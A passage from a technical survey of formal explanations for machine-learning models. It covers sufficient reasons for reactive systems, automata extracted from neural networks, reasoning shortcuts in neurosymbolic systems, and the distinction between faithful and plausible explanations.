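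| DNA motifs | Known recurring patterns in real DNA | 810 sequences of 62 to 2,000 letters, 1,246 on average |
| Mazes | Paths to the exit in 861 mazes, from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 cells | Five failed paths per maze |

The runs that finished took between 19 and 24 seconds on average, depending on the search strategy, and found about 50 sufficient reasons and 255 contrastive explanations per word. The reasons averaged 11 characters. These figures overstate the method's performance because they exclude the runs that did not finish, including about 1,000 on the mazes. The packet automaton is non-deterministic, and the software could not convert it into a deterministic one, so the time bound does not apply to it. The program could still handle it, and first listing all the single characters that could reverse the decision helped a great deal.

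Timeouts are unavoidable for some words because a decision can have too many sufficient reasons to list in the time allowed. If a decision has ten non-overlapping contrastive explanations of two characters each, a sufficient reason must contain one character from each, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sufficient reasons. In a further test on artificial patterns, the unfinished runs had already found about 52,000 sufficient reasons on average, but only about 540 contrastive explanations.

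This problem doesn't affect an auditor who wants to check one stated reason, but it matters for formal feature attribution, which needs the full list of reasons. The maze example raises doubts about whether the full list is worth the time it takes. In one maze, a final step to the right guarantees that a 13-step path is rejected, so every repair of the same length has to change that step. Yet its attribution is only 0.125, tied for the lowest of the steps that matter, because it appears in just one of the eight reasons.

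The experiments measured speed only. Nobody has yet shown that people find these explanations of strings useful.

### Systems that never stop

A controller for traffic lights or a shared printer never reaches the end of its input. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) extends the definitions to such systems. At each time step the system receives inputs and produces outputs, and a run is the infinite record of both. Formulas in linear temporal logic describe runs, using operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"). For example, □◇p means that at every step, p holds then or later, so p holds infinitely often.

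Let π be a run that satisfies a formula φ, called the effect. An event is an input at a particular time. A set R of events is a sufficient reason for the effect when

for every run τ of the system: (τ agrees with π on all events in R) → τ satisfies φ.

The paper's main example is an arbiter that gives two users access to a resource. It grants every request by user 1, but grants requests by user 2 only until user 1 makes a request. After that, user 2 never gets access again. Suppose both users make requests at every step. The single event "user 1 makes a request at time 0" is then a minimal sufficient reason why user 2 never gets access, since nothing either user does later can change that.

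The question of why user 1 keeps getting access forever has no minimal answer. Any infinite set of user 1's requests is sufficient, and removing one request leaves an infinite set that is still sufficient. The deletion algorithm works because it eventually runs out of features to remove, so it would never finish here. Hitting-set duality also holds only partly, although avoiding the effect still requires changing at least one event in every minimal reason.

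Frenkel and Rutman Moshe solve this by letting a reason be a property of the inputs instead of a list of events. For user 1, the property is □◇r₁, meaning user 1 keeps making requests. They define the minimal temporal reason as the weakest property of the inputs that holds in the run and guarantees the effect, and prove that there is always exactly one.

The minimal temporal reason is unique, but it is the set of all input sequences for which the system shows the effect, so it is the same for every run that shows it. A lender who explained a loan approval this way would tell the applicant, "Your application was one of those we accept." Such a reason is informative if it has a short description, as □◇r₁ does. Otherwise it just restates the system's behavior.

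Checking that a set of events is sufficient is PSPACE-complete when the run and the set both eventually repeat and so have a finite description. The paper's introduction claims the same for minimal sets of events, but its proofs show only that checking those is at least as hard. On small benchmarks, the prototype took about 0.4 seconds to check each temporal reason, and the minimal ones it found needed automata with at most four states. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe wrote each test system into the code by hand, so these times are weak evidence of how fast the prototype would be on industrial controllers.

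### Networks that act over several steps

A neural network that steers a robot also makes a sequence of decisions, each of which affects its next input. For example, a network might move a robot forward by at most 1 meter per step whenever the nearest wall is more than 2 meters away. If the first reading is 5 meters, the next two must be at least 4 and 3 meters, so the robot will move forward three times. The first reading is therefore enough to explain all three decisions together, whereas separate explanations would each need their own distance reading.

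In 2023, Bassan and colleagues narrowed the verifier's search by using the limits on how a system can move from one step to the next. But the shorter explanation depends on those limits being true. If a person can walk in front of the robot, its first reading no longer guarantees its second, and a proof that ignores this possibility holds only where no people are present. An auditor would have to examine the model of the surroundings as carefully as the network.

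In other systems the network only labels events, and rules derive the conclusions. *A Scalable Reasoning and Learning Approach for Neural-Symbolic Stream Fusion* (Le-Phuoc, Eiter and Le-Tuan, 2021) describes one for traffic video. An object detector turns each frame into facts such as det(b1, car, 0.8), which means that box b1 contains a car with confidence 0.8. The stream assigns a set of such facts to each point in time, and a window selects the facts from the last few points. Under one rule, a car has entered the camera's view if the detector finds it with a confidence of at least 0.8 and it was not in view during the preceding window. Under another, a car has left if the window contains no detection of it.

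Some rules are strict, while others have weights that the system learns from labeled data. An interpretation of the scene loses probability for every weighted rule it breaks, and the system reports the most probable interpretation. This makes reasons longer, because a reason that guarantees the conclusion that a car has left must fix the absence of a detection at every point in the window and also rule out any change elsewhere that would make another interpretation more probable.

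Windows make the problem manageable, because a rule that looks only at a window has a finite input even if the stream never ends. But a proof about the rules takes the detector's labels as given. In an example from Le-Phuoc and colleagues, one car hides another for three frames, and standard tracking software treats the hidden car as a new one when it reappears. In neurosymbolic systems generally, a learned symbol may not represent the thing it is named after.

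### Extracting an automaton from a network

The packet-inspection automaton came from signatures of known traffic. A neural network has no such specification, so anyone who wants an automaton must extract one. Many methods build on an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987:

1. Ask the network about short words, and record which ones it accepts.
2. Sort the beginnings of words into states. Two beginnings need different states if some ending leads the network to accept one and reject the other.
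3. When every beginning plus one more symbol fits an existing state, propose an automaton.
4. Look for a word on which the automaton and the network disagree. If there is one, use it to refine the states and repeat.

Suppose a network accepts strings with an odd number of 1s. It rejects the empty string and accepts *1*, so these need different states. The strings *0* and *11* behave like the empty string whatever symbols follow, so they share its state. The method therefore produces a two-state automaton.

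Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav applied queries and counterexamples to recurrent networks in 2018. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The method's weak point is its search for a word on which the network and the model extracted from it disagree. One such word shows that the model is inaccurate, but a search that finds none doesn't prove the two equivalent unless it covered every word.

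In favorable cases, the extracted automaton captures how the network computes its decisions as well as the decisions themselves. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network on the odd-or-even task with strings of up to 10 symbols, and it then solved strings of up to 10,000. They treated each distinct hidden state as a state of an automaton. Early in training, these states formed a branching tree that only fitted the training strings. Later, the states merged until finitely many remained, and the network began to get strings of every length right. Once two strings leave a recurrent network in exactly the same hidden state, it must treat them alike whatever symbols follow. After they removed redundant states, the extracted automaton was the two-state one.

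This happened only with enough training data and small enough initial weights. It also depends on the hidden state that a recurrent network passes from one step to the next. Van Rossem and Saxe also trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a different task, subtraction with remainders, and found no clear merging of hidden states. They did see a similar pattern in the transformer's attention, which determines how much each position draws on the others, but nobody yet knows how to read an automaton from it.

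Real inputs are often numbers, which makes the alphabet infinite. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) handles this by labelling transitions with ranges of numbers. The program builds a tree from recorded runs of the network and merges tree states when the network's hidden states there are similar. On 14 small test languages, the automata had at most four states and agreed with the networks on 100% of the test words. The setting was favourable, because the user has to choose in advance how to divide up the numbers, and the numerical test languages depended only on whether each number was negative. Slimi and colleagues warn that such an automaton may accept words that the network rejects.

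Ranges don't help when a decision depends on comparing numbers at different positions. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, use automata with registers that store earlier values. One of their examples recognizes a rising share price by its higher highs and higher lows. It accepts 0, −1, 5, 3, 7, 9, 6, 8, because the lows (−1, 3, 6) and the highs (5, 9) both rise. Three registers hold the last low, the last high and the previous price. They find automata that imitate a given network by making random changes and mostly keeping the improvements.

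The program then looks for a small change to an input that would reverse the surrogate's decision. For a fixed number of registers, an exact algorithm can do this in polynomial time, even if the change makes the sequence longer or shorter. Whenever the program finds such a change, it tests the changed input on the network. Of 190 runs, one for each combination of task, network and distance measure, 142 found a small change that reversed the network's decision, 38 ended with an accepted surrogate, and 10 were inconclusive. The accepted surrogates agreed with their networks on at least 95.2% of validation samples, with a median of 99.6%.

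The same experiments show that a surrogate and the network can differ near an input on which they agree. In the runs that reached a conclusion, the program discarded 1,837 altered inputs that had reversed a candidate surrogate's decision but not the network's. Without a check against the network, each would have been a false explanation of the network.

### A correct grammar for a network that breaks it

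A finite automaton cannot check whether brackets balance when they can be nested to any depth, because it would have to count without limit. *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) therefore uses tree automata, which work on the nested structure of a string instead of reading it from left to right. The paper applies the method to a transformer that another researcher had trained to accept balanced strings such as "(())" and reject all others.

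The extracted grammar had two rules and correctly described balanced brackets, the task the network was supposed to learn, but the network had not learned it. The older method that produced the grammar records all unbalanced strings as rejected, without using the network's outputs on them. When da Silva and Yovine changed the method to query the network, it made 12,001 queries with unbalanced strings, and the network accepted 9,535 of them.

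The learning program chose those strings, so the 79% does not estimate how often the network accepts a random unbalanced string. But even one unbalanced string that the network accepts would have refuted the grammar as a description of the network. The paper also reports 100% agreement, but this is between the grammars from the two versions of the method. Neither figure measures agreement with the network. The older method's random checks could not have revealed the problem, because they also counted every unbalanced string as rejected.

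### What random samples can establish

If a surrogate and a network disagree on a share ε of inputs, the chance that n independent random samples all show agreement is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 4,605, this is just under 1%. An auditor who finds no disagreement in 4,605 such samples can therefore say with 99% confidence that the two disagree on at most 0.1% of inputs.

The surrogate must be fixed before the sampling starts. A program that keeps revising its surrogate gets a new chance to pass by luck with every attempt. da Silva and Yovine allow for this by using a larger sample at each check. For the i-th check they draw

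n(i) = (1/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2)

samples, which keeps the total risk of wrongly passing a surrogate below δ however many checks there are. Hong and colleagues use 600 samples per round and tolerate up to 30 disagreements. For a single round, this supports at least 90% agreement with 95% confidence. Their runs could last ten rounds, and since the risks add up, the same calculation guarantees only 50% confidence for a run of that length. They explain how to correct for this with somewhat larger samples.

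A more basic limit is that the result holds only for the distribution that supplied the samples. For example, only about one in 20,000 random strings of 1,000 brackets is balanced, so a surrogate that rejects every string would pass the 4,605-sample test against a perfect bracket checker about 79% of the time. The statistical conclusion would be true, since the two disagree on far fewer than 0.1% of these strings, but the surrogate would miss all the balanced strings that the checker is meant to find.

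### Why the proof stays with the surrogate

Characters that provably guarantee the surrogate's decision also guarantee the network's decision only if the network agrees with the surrogate on every word that contains those characters in the same positions. Sampling cannot establish this. A reason that fixes three letters covers one in 26³ = 17,576 words of a given length. The network could contradict the surrogate on every covered word except the one being explained, and the overall disagreement could still be below 0.006%, well within the 0.1% that the samples allow.

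Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method proves only that small changes cannot reverse the surrogate's decision, and that the network "may still flip" nearby. Contrastive explanations are safer to transfer from the surrogate to the network, because anyone can run the altered input through the network and see whether the decision changes. The surrogate can at best provide candidate sufficient reasons, which a verifier must then prove for the network. An automaton learned from examples has no provable link to the network, unlike the merged networks of Bassan and colleagues.

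Verifying the network directly requires the heavy computation that the surrogate was meant to avoid. Existing checkers for recurrent networks and transformers also typically fix the input length in advance. Hong and colleagues used a distance measure that lets a sequence stretch or shrink in time, and for all 38 combinations of task and network they found an altered sequence that reversed the network's decision. In 36 of these cases, the altered sequence had a different length from the original, so a fixed-length checker could not have found it.

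## Neurosymbolic systems and the meaning of their symbols

Rules extracted from a network may not match the network. A neurosymbolic system avoids this problem because its rules produce the decision. The rules alone don't fully explain that decision, despite such systems' reputation for being self-explanatory, because an explanation also has to account for the symbols that the network passes to the rules.

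### An argument with three premises

Suppose the invented lender uses a network to read scanned documents and set *income*, *no_debt* and *guarantor* to 1 or 0. The rule stays the same, and the letter still cites sufficient income and no debts. The letter now depends on three premises.

1. The rule accepts every application in which *income* and *no_debt* are 1.
2. Certain pixels in this applicant's documents guarantee that the network sets both symbols to 1.
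3. *Income* is 1 only for people who earn enough, and *no_debt* is 1 only for people without debts.

A solver can prove the first premise, and a verifier can prove the second if the network is small enough. Together, the premises give a sufficient reason for the whole system's decision, since any application with those pixels gets the loan. Both proofs would still hold if the symbols had different names.

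The third premise is about symbol grounding, the link between a symbol and the thing its name refers to. Neither program can prove this premise, because nobody has a formula that picks out the scans of people without debts, which is why the lender needs a network to read the documents.

### From the decision back to the pixels

Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, prove the first two premises one at a time, starting from the decision. Their method is for systems in which a network κ_η labels several images independently and a rule κ_σ combines the labels:

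c = κ_σ(κ_η(x₁), …, κ_η(xₙ)).

The program first finds a sufficient reason for the rule's decision, treating the labels as features. For each label in that reason, it then finds pixels that guarantee the label. Together, these pixels form a hierarchical explanation. The program skips the slow pixel search for images whose labels aren't in the reason.

One example compares two handwritten binary numbers with three digits each. The network reads every digit as 0 or 1, and the rule decides whether the first number, abc, is greater than the second, xyz:

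4a + 2b + c > 4x + 2y + z.

The numbers are 000 and 101, or 0 and 5, so the answer is "no". The labels a = 0 and x = 1 are enough to guarantee this, because they make the first number at most 3 and the second at least 4. The three zeros of the first number are also enough, because 0 is never greater than the other number, but the program looks for the smallest sufficient reason. The verifier then has to explain only why the network read the first digit of each number as it did.

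Paul and colleagues tested the method on systems built with Scallop, a language that connects networks to logical rules. The tasks were comparing binary numbers, checking whether a string of handwritten 0s and 1s fits a pattern, and finding the length of the shortest path through a 5-by-5 Pac-Man grid that avoids ghosts. For each task, they trained a purely neural system that maps the images directly to the answer. The table gives the average explanation size in pixels and the average time.

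| | Comparison (6 digits) | Pattern (10 digits) | Shortest path (25 cells) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, neurosymbolic | 99.90% | 99.78% | 100% |
| Accuracy, purely neural | 98.54% | 96.70% | 89.15% |
| Pixels in the input | 4,704 | 7,840 | 10,000 |
| Hierarchical explanation, with proof | 1,413 in 2.1 min | 1,422 in 2.7 min | 1,617 in 8.2 min |
| SHAP on the neurosymbolic system | 430 in 8.9 min | 435 in 25.9 min | 456 in 20.8 hours |
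| SHAP on the purely neural system | 2,687 in 7 s | 4,474 in 10 s | 7,038 in 5.2 min |

Only the hierarchical explanations have a guarantee, which covers the whole feature space. SHAP's explanations of the neurosymbolic systems are shorter, but their pixels are spread over all the images, including images that weren't needed to apply the rule. Using SHAP instead of the verifier only in the second step takes about a second but loses the guarantee.

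The purely neural systems were too large for the verifier, Marabou, so Paul and colleagues explained them only with SHAP. They treat the length of those explanations as evidence for neurosymbolic systems. This evidence is weak because a list of pixels with high SHAP scores is not a sufficient reason, and nobody knows how long the sufficient reasons of the purely neural systems would be. A stronger argument for neurosymbolic systems is that rules do the reasoning, so the networks can be small enough to verify. The digit reader, for example, has two hidden layers of ten neurons each.

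Nearly all the reduction in explanation size comes from the rule. In the path task, the average explanation contains 16% of the pixels, and the cells it draws on make up 18% of the grid. It keeps about 91% of the pixels within those cells. A person can easily see which cells mattered but learns almost nothing about why the network detected a ghost in one of them.

The method also requires the network to label each image separately, so it doesn't apply to an object detector that processes a whole picture at once, like the one in the CLEVR system.

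### When fixing the symbol takes more than fixing the decision

A hierarchical explanation is not always minimal when the reasons found in both steps are minimal, although Paul and colleagues state that it is. Suppose a network reads one handwritten digit and the rule is "accept if the digit is at least 5". The network labels the image "7", so the rule accepts it. The second step finds pixels that guarantee the label "7", so they must rule out a 9 as well as a 1. But the rule would accept a 9 too, so any pixels needed only to rule out a 9 are superfluous.

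A counterexample needs only two pixels, p and q. Suppose the network labels an image "1" if p is 0, "7" if p is 1 and q is 0, and "9" if both are 1. For the image with p = 1 and q = 0, fixing both pixels is necessary to guarantee the label "7", but fixing p alone guarantees acceptance because "7" and "9" are both accepted. The hierarchical explanation {p, q} is therefore sufficient but not minimal.

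The claim does hold over the whole feature space if every symbol has only two values and the network can produce both. Dropping a pixel then allows some label to flip, and that flip can change the decision because the rule's reason was minimal. The claim therefore holds for the tasks with binary digits, but not necessarily for the path task, where a cell can be empty or contain the player, the flag or a ghost.

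For the digit rule, one can fix the flaw by asking the verifier whether the label can fall below 5 instead of whether it can differ from 7. With several images, the labels that one image can safely take depend on the others. One could then run the deletion algorithm on the whole system, starting from the hierarchical explanation, but each verifier call would have to cover the rule and all the relevant images together. The flaw gives auditors some explanations that are longer than necessary, but it doesn't make them false.

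### Right decisions from wrong symbols

The first two premises can both be true while the third is false. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a car whose network looks for pedestrians and red lights in dashcam images. The rule is to stop if there is either. Developers usually label each training image only with the correct decision, because labeling every symbol is expensive. A network that has swapped the two symbols would make the same decisions as one that has learned them correctly.

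| Scene | Correct network | Swapped network | Decision of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | neither | neither | go |
| Pedestrian only | *pedestrian* | *red_light* | stop |
| Red light only | *red_light* | *pedestrian* | stop |
| Both | both | both | stop |

The swapped network never causes a wrong decision, so no test of the decisions can detect the error. If the four scenes are equally common, each of its symbols is wrong half the time. Marconato and colleagues use the term "reasoning shortcut" for correct decisions reached through symbols with the wrong meaning.

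The error becomes dangerous when the rule changes. Suppose an ambulance uses the same network with an extra rule that it may go in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. When a pedestrian is crossing and there is no red light, the network swaps the two concepts and predicts a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on.

The explanations are wrong even before that. When the car stops for a pedestrian, the stated reason is a red light. A hierarchical explanation would prove that certain pixels guarantee the symbol *red_light*. Those pixels may well show the pedestrian, so in this case someone who looks at them could notice the mistake.

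The lender's rule allows the same kind of shortcut, since *no_debt* and *guarantor* have the same weight. If the lender trains its document reader only on past loan decisions, the network may learn to set *no_debt* to 1 for people who have a guarantor. Every loan decision would still follow the rule, but the letter would tell people with debts that they have none.

Shortcuts also affect systems that act over time. Marconato and colleagues describe a software agent that must collect a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door. The finite automaton that defines its reward treats the two objects alike, so the agent can confuse them without losing reward. The confusion causes trouble only when a new task involves just one of them.

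A network can also satisfy a rule without learning anything about the rule's subject. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes this for rules of the form "if P then Q", which a network can make true in every case by learning never to report P. For example, a network trained only on the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" could satisfy it perfectly by never reporting pedestrians.

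These examples are simple, but shortcuts occur throughout the standard tests of neurosymbolic systems. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) presents rsbench, a collection of tasks for measuring the quality of a system's symbols as well as its decisions. It concludes that learning good symbols is "a far-from-solved problem" for both neurosymbolic and purely neural models.

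### How many readings fit the rules

The training method explains why shortcuts are so common. In systems such as DeepProbLog, the probability of a decision y for an input x is the sum of the probabilities of all symbol assignments s that lead to y under the rules:

P(y | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over every s that gives y.

If the correct decision is "stop", training raises the combined probability of "pedestrian only", "red light only" and "both", and it doesn't matter which of them gets the increase. Rader and Russo also point out that when hundreds of thousands of assignments lead to the same answer, the training signal may carry very little information for the network.

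To count the shortcuts, let α be the function that takes the true symbols g of an input to the symbols the network reports, and let β be the function that takes symbols to a decision. α is a shortcut if it differs from the correct reading and

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

In the driving example, three combinations lead to "stop" and one leads to "go". A network that could learn any α could map each "stop" combination to any of the three, which gives 3³ = 27 readings. One is correct, and the other 26 are shortcuts. The number of readings grows very quickly, because M combinations that share a decision contribute a factor of Mᴹ.

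Rules prevent shortcuts when they give every combination of symbol values a different decision. For example, a system that learns to output 2·C₁ + C₂ from two binary symbols, C₁ and C₂, has to get both right, because the four combinations give four different totals. Most useful rules don't give each combination its own decision, because they are meant to reduce many situations to a few decisions.

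More varied training data can help remove shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues use a system that reads two digits and outputs their sum. Suppose it trains on only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 and still get both sums right. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut, because 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to read 5 correctly, and the other sums then determine 3, 4 and 2.

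The number of shortcuts also depends on the network's structure. In a system that reports whether two binary digits differ, there are 15 shortcuts if one network reads both images together and can learn any α. If the same network reads each image separately, the only shortcut is to swap 0 and 1 everywhere. A network that learns this swap gets every decision right while misreading every digit. The number comparison used by Paul and colleagues has no such shortcut, although they too trained the network only on final answers. Swapping 0 and 1 would reverse the order of any two different numbers, and reading every digit the same way would make all numbers equal. A single training example in which the first number is greater therefore rules out all the wrong readings. An auditor's grounds for trusting the symbols can thus differ greatly between two tasks that use the same kind of digit images.

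Once the count is zero, any network in a probabilistic system such as DeepProbLog that fits the decisions perfectly must have learned the intended symbols, assuming unlimited data, inputs that determine the true symbols, and rules that determine the decision. With finite data, a weaker guarantee holds for a single network that reads k symbols separately. If repeating one value k times always gives a different decision from repeating another, as with sums, the upper bound on the symbol error shrinks with the k-th root of the decision error. For two digits, making the decision error 100 times smaller makes that bound only 10 times smaller.

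### Checking for shortcuts before training

One can also look for shortcuts in the rules before training a network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example in which a network has to learn four kinds of image, which are meant to be the digits 0 to 3. The rules are that the first and fourth kinds add up to 3, and so do the second and third. Eight readings fit these rules, including the intended one, (0,1,2,3), and others such as (0,2,1,3) and (3,1,2,0). Adding the rule that the second kind is 1 leaves two readings (the paper's introduction mistakenly gives four). Fixing the label of the first kind as well leaves only the intended one.

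Their program uses answer-set programming to search for a reading, other than the intended one, that fits the rules. This problem is coNP-complete, so it can take exponential time in the worst case, but simpler tests can give wrong results. For example, suppose three kinds of image stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each kind to be one more than the last, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two labels breaks a rule, but shifting all three by one breaks none. A test that only tried swaps would miss this shortcut. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) builds on this analysis and separates relabelings that preserve the rules themselves from those that preserve only the set of solutions.

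An auditor who receives a certificate that a set of rules is free of shortcuts should check what the search covered. Takemura and colleagues mostly consider readings in which no two kinds of image share a label. Under that restriction, the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6 determine all the digits from 0 to 4. Without it, a network could also satisfy the sums by reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. Ordinary training on the sums does not prevent a network from merging digits in this way. The program can also search for such readings if the user requests it.

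### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols in the training images. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut this way requires labels for every combination of symbols, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Large pretrained models could do the labeling, but they make mistakes even on basic visual concepts. If the system also learns its rules from data, the rules can be wrong even when the symbols are correct.

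Finding out what the symbols mean after training and renaming them works if the network has swapped *pedestrian* and *red_light*, but not if it outputs *red_light* for both, because the symbol then no longer distinguishes them.

Adding a second task that uses the same symbols can remove shortcuts without requiring labels for the symbols, but the choice of task needs care. In the example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, suppose the system must also report whether the first digit is greater. That excludes the wrong reading given earlier, but reading 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 still fits. Marconato and colleagues recommend asking for the product as well as the sum, and state that only the correct reading then remains. This is wrong, because swapping 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sum nor the product. Asking for the sum, the product and the comparison together leaves only the correct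 reading. Since experts can overlook a shortcut in an example with four digits, a developer should check the rules with a solver rather than by inspection.

Prototypes need far fewer labels. The developer provides a few labeled examples of each symbol, and the network assigns symbols according to how close an image is to those examples in its internal representation. If the images of each symbol form separate clusters there, one labeled example per symbol can remove as many shortcuts as full labeling. This condition is much harder to confirm for pedestrians than for handwritten 7s.

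The results on realistic images are discouraging. Marconato and colleagues list four remedies that researchers have tried on BDD-OIA, the dashcam dataset behind the driving example: symbol labels, prototypes, labels that the system infers from the rules, and a penalty for using too few symbols. None prevented all shortcuts, although symbol labels and prototypes had both succeeded on tests with digits and on computer-generated scenes.

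If shortcuts remain, a system can at least indicate which symbols are doubtful. Ordinary neurosymbolic systems tend to give high confidence scores even to badly grounded symbols, so those scores don't show which symbols are doubtful. A method called bears trains several networks, usually 5 to 10, and encourages them to learn different readings that all fit the decisions. One network might take pedestrians for red lights while another does the reverse, but they would agree on green lights. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence for the first two symbols and high confidence for the third. The low-confidence symbols are then the ones worth labeling by hand.

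A single network often can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because many systems treat the symbols as independent to keep the calculations fast. For example, if the task is to report whether two digits differ and the images show 1 and 0, a suitably uncertain network would give (1,0) and (0,1) a probability of 50% each. A network that treats the digits as independent and gives each a 50% chance of being 0 or 1 also assigns 25% each to (0,0) and (1,1), although neither fits the correct answer. NeSyDM, a newer method, avoids this by predicting the symbols step by step, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. It needs only one model and performs as well as bears or better. Neither method corrects the symbols, and agreement among the networks in bears doesn't prove that a symbol is right, since they may all have learned the same wrong reading.

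### Explanations in prototypes and concepts

Some researchers want to state formal explanations in terms that mean more to people than pixels. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2026) does this for ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares parts of a picture with prototypes taken from training images. The classifier measures how strongly each prototype matches the picture, then scores each class by a weighted sum of the matches, using separate weights for each class. Its usual explanation is a fixed number of the strongest matches.

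An invented example with two species of penguin shows what can go wrong.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Match in picture A | Match in picture B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Picture A scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the classifier chooses royal. It chooses emperor for picture B, which scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. The strongest single match in both pictures is the royal beak, so an explanation that shows only the strongest match would be the same for both, even though the decisions are opposite.

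An abductive latent explanation adds matches until they guarantee the class. For picture A, the royal beak at 8 and the neck patch at 3 are enough. Because these are the two strongest, every other match is between 0 and 3. In the worst case for royal, the emperor beak and black back both match at 3 and the yellow crests at 0. Royal still wins by 95 to 81. The neck patch counts in favor of emperor, but the explanation includes it because, as the second-strongest match, it limits how strong the rest can be.

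Such explanations are long. ProtoPNet's ten strongest matches were usually not enough to guarantee the class. On average, a guarantee took 41 prototypes for CIFAR-10 and 239 for a dataset of 200 bird species, and only handwritten digits needed fewer than ten. Incorrect decisions generally needed more prototypes than correct ones. For a dataset of cars, the average was 12 when the classifier was right and 141 when it was wrong, so a very long explanation may be a useful warning that the decision is wrong.

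The calculation needs no solver, so it is practical for networks far too large for the pixel-level methods. But it starts from the network's internal representation, so it doesn't identify the pixels that guarantee a match. The prototypes' names are also not part of the model. Soria and colleagues added "royal beak" and the other labels to make their example easier to follow, and they acknowledge that prototypes are not directly linked to human concepts.

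*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) starts from named concepts instead. It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same mathematical space. Captions that mention a harbor, for instance, are used to find a direction in that space for "harbor". A learned linear map connects the space to the studied classifier's internal representation. The method can then erase a concept from an image's representation and test whether the predicted class changes.

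In this setting, a sufficient reason is a minimal set of concepts that, when kept, preserves the class no matter which of the other concepts the program erases. For one set of ship images, the concept "harbor" was enough. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the class. Canizales and colleagues report that a few short explanations cover most of the images in the groups they studied, including images they had not used to find the explanations.

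With n concepts, there are 2ⁿ possible erasures, too many to test one by one. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the decision away from the original class, so a single run with all the other concepts erased is enough. They support this assumption with experiments but don't prove it, so the certainty of the explanation depends on those experiments. In practice, erasing one concept can also alter others.

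Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the 2ⁿ edited versions of one image's representation. If "harbor" is a sufficient reason for classifying one picture as a ship, a different picture with a harbor may still get another class. The name "harbor" also depends on how CLIP relates captions to images and on how well the linear map carries that relation over to the classifier. An auditor who wants to rely on the name would have to test both on pictures whose contents people have checked.

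## Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Names such as "harbor" and "royal beak" make an explanation easier to believe, whether or not they are accurate. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes how the model decides. The two are easy to confuse because readers can judge how convincing an explanation is but usually cannot check whether it is faithful.

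### Each without the other

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the distinction for programs that process language. In one example, a system has an extra component that writes a reason for each decision. The component learns to imitate reasons that people wrote, but nothing ensures that its reasons reflect how the model made the decision. Rationales written by language models raise the same problem. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when, for instance, a judge relies on it to understand why a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

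The digit images show that a faithful explanation can be implausible. A mass of pixels at the bottom of the picture provably guaranteed the network's classification, but few people would accept those pixels as the reason the picture shows a 1.

An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although every highlight is unfaithful. Asking people to rate explanations is no better a test, because anyone who could recognize a faithful explanation would already understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking, and the network that swapped pedestrians and red lights is an example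 of why.

### Faithful to what?

Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. "Reasoning process" could mean the decisions the model makes or the steps it takes to reach them. Suppose the invented lender replaces its neuron with a table listing the decision for each of the eight possible applicants. Every applicant gets the same decision as before, but the neuron reached it by adding up numbers and comparing the total with a threshold, while using the table only requires looking up a row.

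The neuron and the table compute the same function, so they have the same sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations. The same would be true of a large network and an enormous table of its outputs. Even a complete list of the sufficient reasons for every decision could not show whether the lender was running the neuron or the table.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The neuron and the table are a counterexample, because they make the same predictions through different mechanisms. A method that explained them differently would fail a faithfulness test based on this assumption. Sufficient reasons pass, provided the program tests the features in the same order, but they pass because they contain no information about the mechanism.

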